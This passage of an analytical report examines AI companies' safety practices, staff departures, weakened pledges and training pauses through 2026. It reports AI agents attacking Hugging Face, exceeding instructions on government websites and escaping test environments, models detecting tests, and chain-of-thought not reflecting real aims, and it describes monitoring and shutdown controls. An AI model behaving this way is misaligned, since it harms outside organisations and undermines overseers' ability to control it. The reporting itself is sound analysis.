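OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved the launch of a model called Astra that week after the model failed the company's own safety tests. OpenAI's tests can therefore still stop a launch, but only over dangers they detect, and Robinson was worried about dangers that careful planning would have revealed.

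### Why people say they left

Robinson was one of many people who left OpenAI or Anthropic with a public warning between 2024 and 2026. They gave quite different reasons for leaving, though news reports often present their departures as a single exodus.

In 2024 the sharpest complaints were about OpenAI's leaders. Kokotajlo quit in April because he had "gradually lost trust" in their ability to handle AGI responsibly, and Leike complained the next month about products and compute. Others who left that year did not share these complaints. Fortune (2024) listed the co-founder John Schulman among the departing safety researchers, but when Schulman moved to Anthropic, he wrote that he was leaving to concentrate on alignment, not because OpenAI had failed to support it.

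Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's executives and board on how ready the company was for AGI, left in October 2024, and OpenAI closed his AGI Readiness team as he left. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he wanted more independence, more freedom to publish and time for problems that affect the whole industry. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, he thought that no frontier company was ready for AGI and that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree. His departure is therefore weak evidence of a dispute over safety, though it suggests that OpenAI restricted what he could publish.

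Later complaints were more often about competition between the companies. In January 2025 Steven Adler, who had led safety work at OpenAI, announced his departure and called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside", according to Fortune (2025). He argued that no company knew how to align AGI and that the faster they raced, the less likely anyone was to learn how in time.

Two people who resigned in the same week of February 2026 had other concerns. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. Hers is the clearest objection to how a company makes money. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He did not say what had happened,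 so it is unclear whether commercial pressure was involved.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition "pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety" because falling behind would harm them too much. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as the attack on Hugging Face partly through luck.

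Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew far more attention than any of these. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In his statement, he accuses both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the statement in full.

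Coxon said that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood it well but didn't trust anyone else to act responsibly, so they believed they had to get there first. If he is right, better knowledge of the danger did not make Anthropic slow down. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake.

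### How far can their accounts be trusted?

People who leave are not a random sample of staff, because those who think a company is careful enough have little reason to resign or write an essay about their departure. Researchers also change jobs often for ordinary reasons, and OpenAI lost many people outside safety. Murati and McGrew, who had helped refuse the Superalignment team its chips, both left in September 2024. Showing that safety researchers were unusually unhappy would require comparing their departure rate with that of other researchers at the same company.

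Some former employees also had an interest in making their old employer look bad. Leike went to Anthropic, which benefits if people think OpenAI is careless, and Sutskever started a rival company. Benton's new employer needs AI companies to let in outside evaluators, and he recommends that they do so. This does not apply to Coxon, who said he was leaving the industry. But as a pretraining researcher, he could better judge how fast the companies were moving than how many resources their safety teams received.

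Other pressures keep criticism out of public view. Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign an agreement that let it take back their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company would change its paperwork. Kahn's sources asked him not to name them, some because they feared losing their jobs and others their shares. The Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism. Staff at a company may therefore make few public complaints because they are content or because they are afraid.

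Employees sometimes speak up without resigning. The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was "correct". He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. His statement is stronger evidence than most resignations, because he knows the work and had nothing obvious to gain by embarrassing his employer. It supports Coxon's view of the danger, but not his claim that Anthropic is acting irresponsibly.

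The accounts are most convincing where people with different interests agree. Benton left to join an evaluator, Coxon left the industry and Hubinger stayed, but all three say the companies are not ready for what they are trying to build. Benton and Coxon also say rivalry keeps the companies from stopping. None of the three shows how a particular investor or customer caused a particular cut to safety work. The best evidence on that point is still Superalignment's unmet request for chips.

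### Anthropic with more than 5,000 employees

Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and the company had a safety team before it had a product. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the audience on the day of the listing that the company's "safety-first" culture was a large part of what made it different from other technology companies.

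Both descriptions could be accurate. Suppose 20 of a company's first 100 employees work on safety. If it grows to 5,000 employees and 500 of them work on safety, it has 25 times as many people working on safety, but their share of the staff has halved. New salespeople and engineers may care about safety too, but they didn't join a tiny, unprofitable company because of it. Five people are also a very small sample of a company this size, and early employees of successful start-ups tend to miss how the company used to be.

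Growth matters most if it changes who wins disagreements. A worried researcher can talk directly to the chief executive in a group of 100, but may have to go through several managers in a company of 5,000, and some of those managers have products to launch. It would be useful to know whether Anthropic's safety researchers can still delay a model, and how often they have done so since the company grew.

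### Should safety researchers stay?

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, published an open letter asking researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Bengio (2026) argued that safety work inside them does not slow the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He wrote that he had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

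Bengio also has an interest in the answer, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safe AI. He told his readers that it lacked "time, and people like you". But he admits there are good reasons to stay, since employees have far more information and resources than the public.

Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. By the rough estimate above, Anthropic spends that much on compute for safety research in a little over two months. Anthropic's researchers can also study its strongest models before anyone outside the company sees them. Gan found that extra safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe even when companies respond by racing faster, which also gives some support for staying.

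Many of Benton's former colleagues say they also stay because they fear less conscientious people would take their place. This is a serious argument, but it can justify staying in almost any job, however harmful. Coxon told TIME that many of his colleagues felt "almost resignation". They had accepted that the race would happen and tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

Whether someone should stay depends partly on what they could change. A researcher who can get a dangerous model delayed probably does more good inside the company than outside. The case for staying is weaker if a researcher's managers keep refusing the compute for the work, as Leike's did, and weaker still if the company uses the research mainly to release the next model sooner.

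Staff can also bargain without resigning. Coxon urged researchers to consider calling "for different conditions" instead of working on without objecting. In 2023, OpenAI's employees got Altman reinstated within five days by threatening to leave together. A similar threat over safety would be much harder for a company to ignore than individual resignations.

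## Have companies kept their written safety promises as competition grew?

Since 2023, AI companies have kept many of their written safety promises and added others. They have also weakened some that could have cost them the most, especially the promise to stop if a model became too dangerous. Written promises give employees more bargaining power. They also give outsiders more, because outsiders can compare what a company signed with what it did, and the old text of a promise with the new one.

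### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. Eight more companies signed that September. Apple became the sixteenth company to sign in July 2024, when the White House (2024) called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

The companies' promises included having testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, reporting what the models could and could not do, and protecting the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model.

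Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They gave each company a point for every question on which documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had kept the promise. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

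The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. That works out to eight of the 48 points the 16 companies could have earned on the three questions about it. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, earned none.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its models. The companies had not promised to publish their security measures, and describing them in detail could help thieves. Some signers hardly train models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these problems, but argue that companies could reveal more without losing money or security.

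The six highest scores went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Several of them compete hardest to build the most capable models, which counts against the idea that competition makes companies ignore every promise. But these companies can also afford plenty of staff to write documents. The study cannot show whether the commitments changed what any of them did.

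The wording also left a loophole. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company slightly behind the leaders could have released a new model that it didn't cover. The September version partly closed the loophole by comparing each new model with the same company's previous best.

### How outside experts rate the companies

The Future of Life Institute applies a tougher standard in its Summer 2026 index, which covers the quality of each company's safety work whether or not the company had promised it. Experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available by 3 June 2026, and the institute averaged their grades.

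SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published its own ratings in July 2025. It scored each company's risk management, on paper and in practice, as a percentage of what it thinks a mature system would need.

| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Safety framework | Existential safety | SaferAI rating, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | 33% |
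| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D | 20% |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F | 22% |
| xAI | D | F | D | F | 18% |

OpenAI scored 83% in a study by Wang and colleagues and 33% in one by SaferAI because the first measured whether it had documented what it promised, while the second measured whether its precautions were good enough. A company that promises little can keep all its promises, and so score well in the first study, while still being dangerous.

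Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the experts who graded the companies share the concerns about AI risk that the institute campaigns on. A panel less worried about human extinction would probably have given higher grades for existential safety. The French company Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers add their own safeguards.

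The index also found, relying much less on the experts' opinions, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some had made their promises depend on what competitors do. All four had once banned military uses of their AI and later sought defence work, according to the index. In February 2025, when Google removed its promise not to build AI for weapons, its leaders cited global competition for leadership in AI. They meant rivalry between countries, but defence contracts also bring in revenue.

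### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, with several levels of safeguards, in September 2023. It said at the time that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards were not ready.

Version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, dropped that promise. TIME reported that Anthropic would now consider delaying a model if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The new version also separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In exchange, the company promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

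Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that it made no sense to bind the company alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a subtler reason. He wrote that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*).

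Suppose a test doesn't clearly show whether a model has crossed the threshold. If the researchers decide that it has, the company must stop for a year while its rivals continue. A strict promise can therefore make researchers less honest when they judge test results. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments under this pressure, but the company could also have relieved it by letting someone outside the company decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

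Anthropic gave other reasons too. Its tests had turned out to be too imprecise to show when a model crossed a threshold, governments had not passed the laws it had hoped for, and a single company could hardly achieve some of the strongest safeguards. The complaint about testing is fair. Bengio and colleagues also report that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often detect that they are being tested. But not knowing whether a model is dangerous is at least as good a reason to be more cautious. The problems with testing therefore explain why Anthropic wanted different thresholds better than they explain why it gave up the promise to stop.

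Competition was clearly one cause, since Kaplan said so, but Anthropic already had strong rivals when it made the promise in 2023. By 2026 its models were much closer to the levels at which the promise might force it to stop, and its rivals had not bound themselves in the same way. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would drop such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors and suppliers of compute would not tolerate a promise that reduced their returns.

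A smaller change in May 2025 fits that prediction. About a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third level of safeguards, which it turned on for the first time with that model. The standard no longer required protecting the model against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with broad access to the company's systems. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that this was part of the reason Anthropic's rating had fallen. No new law required the change. Anthropic may have found that the original standard was impractical, but a company that discovers this just before a launch has a strong incentive to rewrite the rule instead of delaying the release.

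### OpenAI's exception for a careless rival

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, based its precautions only on how dangerous the company's own models were. OpenAI would not release a model that still scored above "medium" after safeguards, and would not further develop one that still scored above "high".

In April 2025 OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must first confirm that the overall risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the chance of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

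OpenAI's framework covers both misuse and loss of control. The exception makes some sense for misuse, because OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm if criminals can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because a second system that nobody can control is a new danger even if one already exists.

The exception could also let one company's carelessness lower standards at others. Suppose four companies each promise to stay a little safer than the least careful developer, and a fifth releases a dangerous model with no safeguards. All four may then lower their standards without breaking their promises. The condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully raise the risk would prevent this if companies applied it strictly, but each company judges for itself whether it has met the condition.

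This change is tied to competition by its own terms, since a rival's behaviour triggers the exception. The same revision removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities that OpenAI must test for under the framework, so OpenAI now deals with it through rules for users. OpenAI may simply have judged that persuasive chatbots are less likely to cause catastrophic harm.

By mid-2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. The Future of Life Institute notes that they would do so only if many well-funded companies in several countries, including China, agreed to stop at the same time on terms that others could verify. Until such an agreement exists, the endorsements don't require either company to slow down. Neither company specified what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it could end.

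### A disputed rule

A company can also keep the wording of a promise but interpret it in its own favor. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI admitted in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard in its framework.

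OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler both read the framework and found no ambiguity.

Haste is a plausible explanation, since OpenAI released the model on the same day that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Another plausible explanation is that the rule was badly drafted. OpenAI's interpretation of the rule would be easier to accept if the company had published it before the rule became an obstacle to a launch.

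### Late and missing safety reports

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later. Google said it normally published such documents when a model left the experimental stage, but users already had access to the experimental version, which was then one of the best models in the world. In August, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the promises Google had made at the Seoul summit.

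Gallagher describes a similar dispute in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a version of Gemini that spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later said Google had done additional tests and found the model safe to launch. Google did not publish those tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a full safety document, which suggested to Gallagher that the updated Deep Think had been running on that model.

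Google may therefore have kept its promise to test and only published late. A delay of one to three weeks matters less if no serious fault appears in that time. But outsiders cannot question the tests before the public starts using the model, and the company gains sales or publicity during those weeks.

xAI's record is worse. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025, when the Seoul promises fell due, but much of it consisted of placeholders. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report, which it published the following month. A more complete framework appeared in August, six months late, and included a clear rule. If a model lied in more than half of its answers on a test called MASK, xAI would not deploy it.

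Gallagher reports that one week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that scored 71.9%. The company said the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it can act on a computer. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just under the limit. The rule may have worked by leading xAI to train a more honest model, or the company may have done just enough to pass the test.

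Competition cannot explain all of this. xAI and Anthropic face the same rivals, but xAI missed its deadline by six months, while Anthropic had published its framework before the Seoul summit. xAI started later and was trying to catch up, which may have made it more willing to skip steps. Its leaders may also have cared less about this kind of promise.

### Thinner promises once the law enforces them

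Anthropic supported SB 53, the California law that penalises companies for breaking their published frameworks. Just before the law took effect, the company wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for it and kept its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher calls the legal version "significantly thinner" because it defines risk levels without binding Anthropic to particular safeguards at each level. OpenAI did much the same a few months later.

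The new law explains these documents better than competition does. If breaking a promise can lead to a penalty, a company's lawyers will want it to promise less. Even a careful company would be reluctant to make a rule legally binding when it might need to change that rule after a surprising test result.

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A public finding that the company had broken the law would probably hurt it more than the fine.

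Gallagher wants someone other than the companies to write the minimum standards, as an independent board does for accounting. An auditor who checks a company against a vague framework will usually find that it complied. According to Gallagher, the policy writer Dean Ball holds the opposing view that AI changes too quickly for legislators to set the right technical standards. An expert board that could revise its rules every few months might satisfy both, but the United States has no such board for AI.

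### Did Anthropic understate how fast it was moving?

The risk reports that Anthropic promised in February 2026 have exposed some of its failures. In the second, published on 14 August, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists. The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed 11-month gap in the filters that screen for help with chemical and biological weapons.

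The report was less open about AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's policy sets an early warning threshold for this at roughly double the normal pace of progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. In the public report, the company said AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

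The evaluator METR read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public wording matched Anthropic's best estimate, but readers could not tell that the estimate was so close to the threshold of two or that Anthropic thought it might already have passed it.

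In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in July posed low catastrophic risk. But METR found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then.

METR published its own investigation on the same day. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR thought AI probably caused most of the increase. These findings do not by themselves prove the August statement wrong, because other factors, such as more compute, also speed up progress. If AI caused 60% of a doubling in pace, for example, AI alone would have made progress 1.6 times as fast.

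Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that the threshold seemed to have "already been crossed". On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic declared in its amended share filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows either basis, so Anthropic could declare this without conceding that its August report had been misleading.

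It is hard to say whether commercial pressure shaped the August wording. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and crossing a danger threshold would have attracted unwelcome attention. But many investors would have welcomed news that its AI was doubling the pace of research. Honest uncertainty explains the wording about as well, since Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected such a large acceleration. Either way, a plain "about two" would have served readers better.

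Competition had a clearer effect on what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions protect Anthropic's lead and may also slow the race, so the company had both a commercial and a safety reason to make them. The public still has to trust METR's judgment without seeing much of the evidence behind it.

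Outside review has become stronger. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report, and by August Anthropic rated that risk "low" instead.

The terms of the reviews have also improved. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review of another part of the August report, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, and METR changed none of its conclusions. For the November investigation, METR saw far more internal data and had the right to disclose whether redactions affected its findings.

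### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

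1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
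4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord mentions that governments may eventually turn these measures into law, but it creates no new legal requirements. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, described the commitments as "voluntary on behalf of the industry" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

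Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the signers had already adopted several of the accord's practices. OpenAI, for example, had a board-level safety committee, but its internal controls had not stopped its agents from reaching Hugging Face. Companies with weak safety arrangements would have to change the most to follow the accord. For xAI, appointing a truly independent auditor and giving a board committee real oversight would be a large change.

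The accord partly answers Kaplan's objection to binding one company alone, because all the signers accept the same duties. But Kaplan was talking about pausing, and the accord sets no level of danger at which a company must stop and no limit on the speed of development. It also doesn't bind rivals that did not sign, including Safe Superintelligence and every Chinese developer.

The accord also does little for the public. Wang and colleagues recommended that future promises be precise, suited to each kind of company, and open to public checking, but under the accord the auditor reports to the company's own board. A researcher who repeated their study in 2028 might have even less published material to work with than they did.

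The government has also kept its framework for testing AI models private. In August 2026 the White House reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and decided not to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

Amodei called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, saw the accord as making self-regulation official after an alarming run of safety failures. Those failures explain the accord at least as well as competition does, since three of the six signers had just disclosed that their models had reached external systems during tests.

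### Promises that companies kept

Companies have most clearly kept their promises on biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help a novice make such weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May and OpenAI with ChatGPT agent in July, each following its own framework. Neither company had proof that its model was dangerous, so both could have argued that the stronger safeguards were unnecessary.

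Companies have also extended their promises. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misaligned models and the use of AI inside the company, and Meta has added provisions on loss of control to its own. The companies made these additions while competition was intense, though they probably made some of them more because of new laws in California and the European Union than out of goodwill.

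The biological safeguards include filters that use compute and sometimes block scientists' harmless questions, but Anthropic and OpenAI could add the safeguards and still sell their models. Pausing, by contrast, would have required Anthropic to stop training, and the company dropped its promise to pause before it ever had to do so.

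## When have companies given up revenue or speed for safety?

In February 2026, Anthropic refused a demand from the US Department of Defense in the same week that it dropped its promise to pause even if other companies did not. The refusal put billions of dollars at risk. Over the next nine months, Anthropic also withheld a powerful model from general release and postponed a training run, and OpenAI paused training twice.

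Companies gave up much more in some of these decisions than in others. A company loses little by delaying a model it could not yet have sold, and a company that pauses after a scandal may be protecting its reputation. To judge each case, it helps to know what the company gave up, what prompted the decision, who benefited, and whether the decision also suited the business.

### Refusing the Pentagon

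The Department of Defense gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Early in 2026 it told its AI suppliers to permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons, and that the law did not yet account for AI's ability to turn scattered data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon replied that it planned neither use, and that a supplier should not decide how the military uses a lawful tool.

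Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused. That day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had mainly used for firms linked to foreign adversaries. The designation stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

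Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal for the Pentagon's classified networks. The company accepted all lawful uses but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Critics replied that those terms mostly restated existing law. Altman, who had publicly opposed the designation of Anthropic, later admitted that the hurried deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI also added more explicit wording on surveillance.

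The contract was worth at most 1.4% of the $14 billion a year that Anthropic was then earning. The designation put far more revenue at risk, because many of Anthropic's business customers also work for the military. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, told a court that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic still earned $17 billion in the third quarter, so the dispute did not stop its growth, though it may have slowed it.

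Anthropic sued in March, filing in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. Later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked Trump's order and one of the designations, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation and scheduled arguments for May. These interim rulings kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but let other agencies use Claude. Neither ruling settled whether the designations were lawful.

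This is the clearest case of a company accepting a loss on principle, because Anthropic knew the threatened penalty before it refused. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend, and OpenAI's head of robotics hardware resigned over the rival deal. Both events support Amodei's view that customers and staff reward good practices, but Anthropic could hardly have counted on good publicity to outweigh the US government's hostility.

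Anthropic gave up more than the people it wanted to protect gained, because the Pentagon found another supplier the same day. The refusal also did not slow the development of AGI. It shows that Anthropic will turn down a customer, which fits its business plan more easily than forgoing a more powerful model would.

### A model for selected customers

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model would not be made generally available. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser, and could write programs to exploit them. Anthropic gave access to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to roughly 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use to repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

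Anthropic gave up the chance to sell its best model to everyone, and people who use the repaired software benefited. But the restriction also had commercial advantages. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous best model, which suggests that it needed a lot of compute, and Anthropic was struggling to serve its existing customers that spring. Limiting access also made it harder for rivals to train their own models on Mythos's answers. A company short of chips might have chosen much the same arrangement even if it wasn't worried about hackers.

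A week later OpenAI offered a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.4 to vetted defenders only. It may have been following Anthropic's example, but its restricted-access programme had begun in February. By August both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, about a month after disclosing that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for the pause. On 7 August, the company had decided that an unreleased model, Astra, might be "Critical" for cybersecurity, and it had promised to halt development at that rating until its protections improved. OpenAI may therefore have paused to keep its promise, even though this delayed development.

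OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it checked its safeguards on smaller runs. Many other jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. OpenAI wrote that the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

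The new monitoring rules will probably be a bigger sacrifice than the two weeks were, because they apply to every run that involves tools and a sufficiently capable model. Automatic detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems to investigate. The system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

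Part of this monitoring relies on reading a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research at Anthropic and elsewhere showing that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in the chain of thought.

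OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But the attack clearly mattered, because OpenAI stopped some research jobs immediately afterwards. The attack also gave the company a business reason for caution, since a second one on an outside organisation could have brought more lawsuits and stricter laws.

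The pause kept Astra from customers only briefly. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and, because demand was so high, had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had decided that Astra might be "Critical".

In response to the August pause, Anthropic told Axios that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. But Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic's models were among those that had escaped test environments that summer.

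OpenAI paused a second time in September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that the company decided to pause a few hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October and links it to a research model that had gained limited internet access. By both accounts, OpenAI stopped because its safeguards had failed, as they had in the summer. It said at the time that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

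OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It wants these documents to become as rigorous as the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, but describes this as a distant goal.

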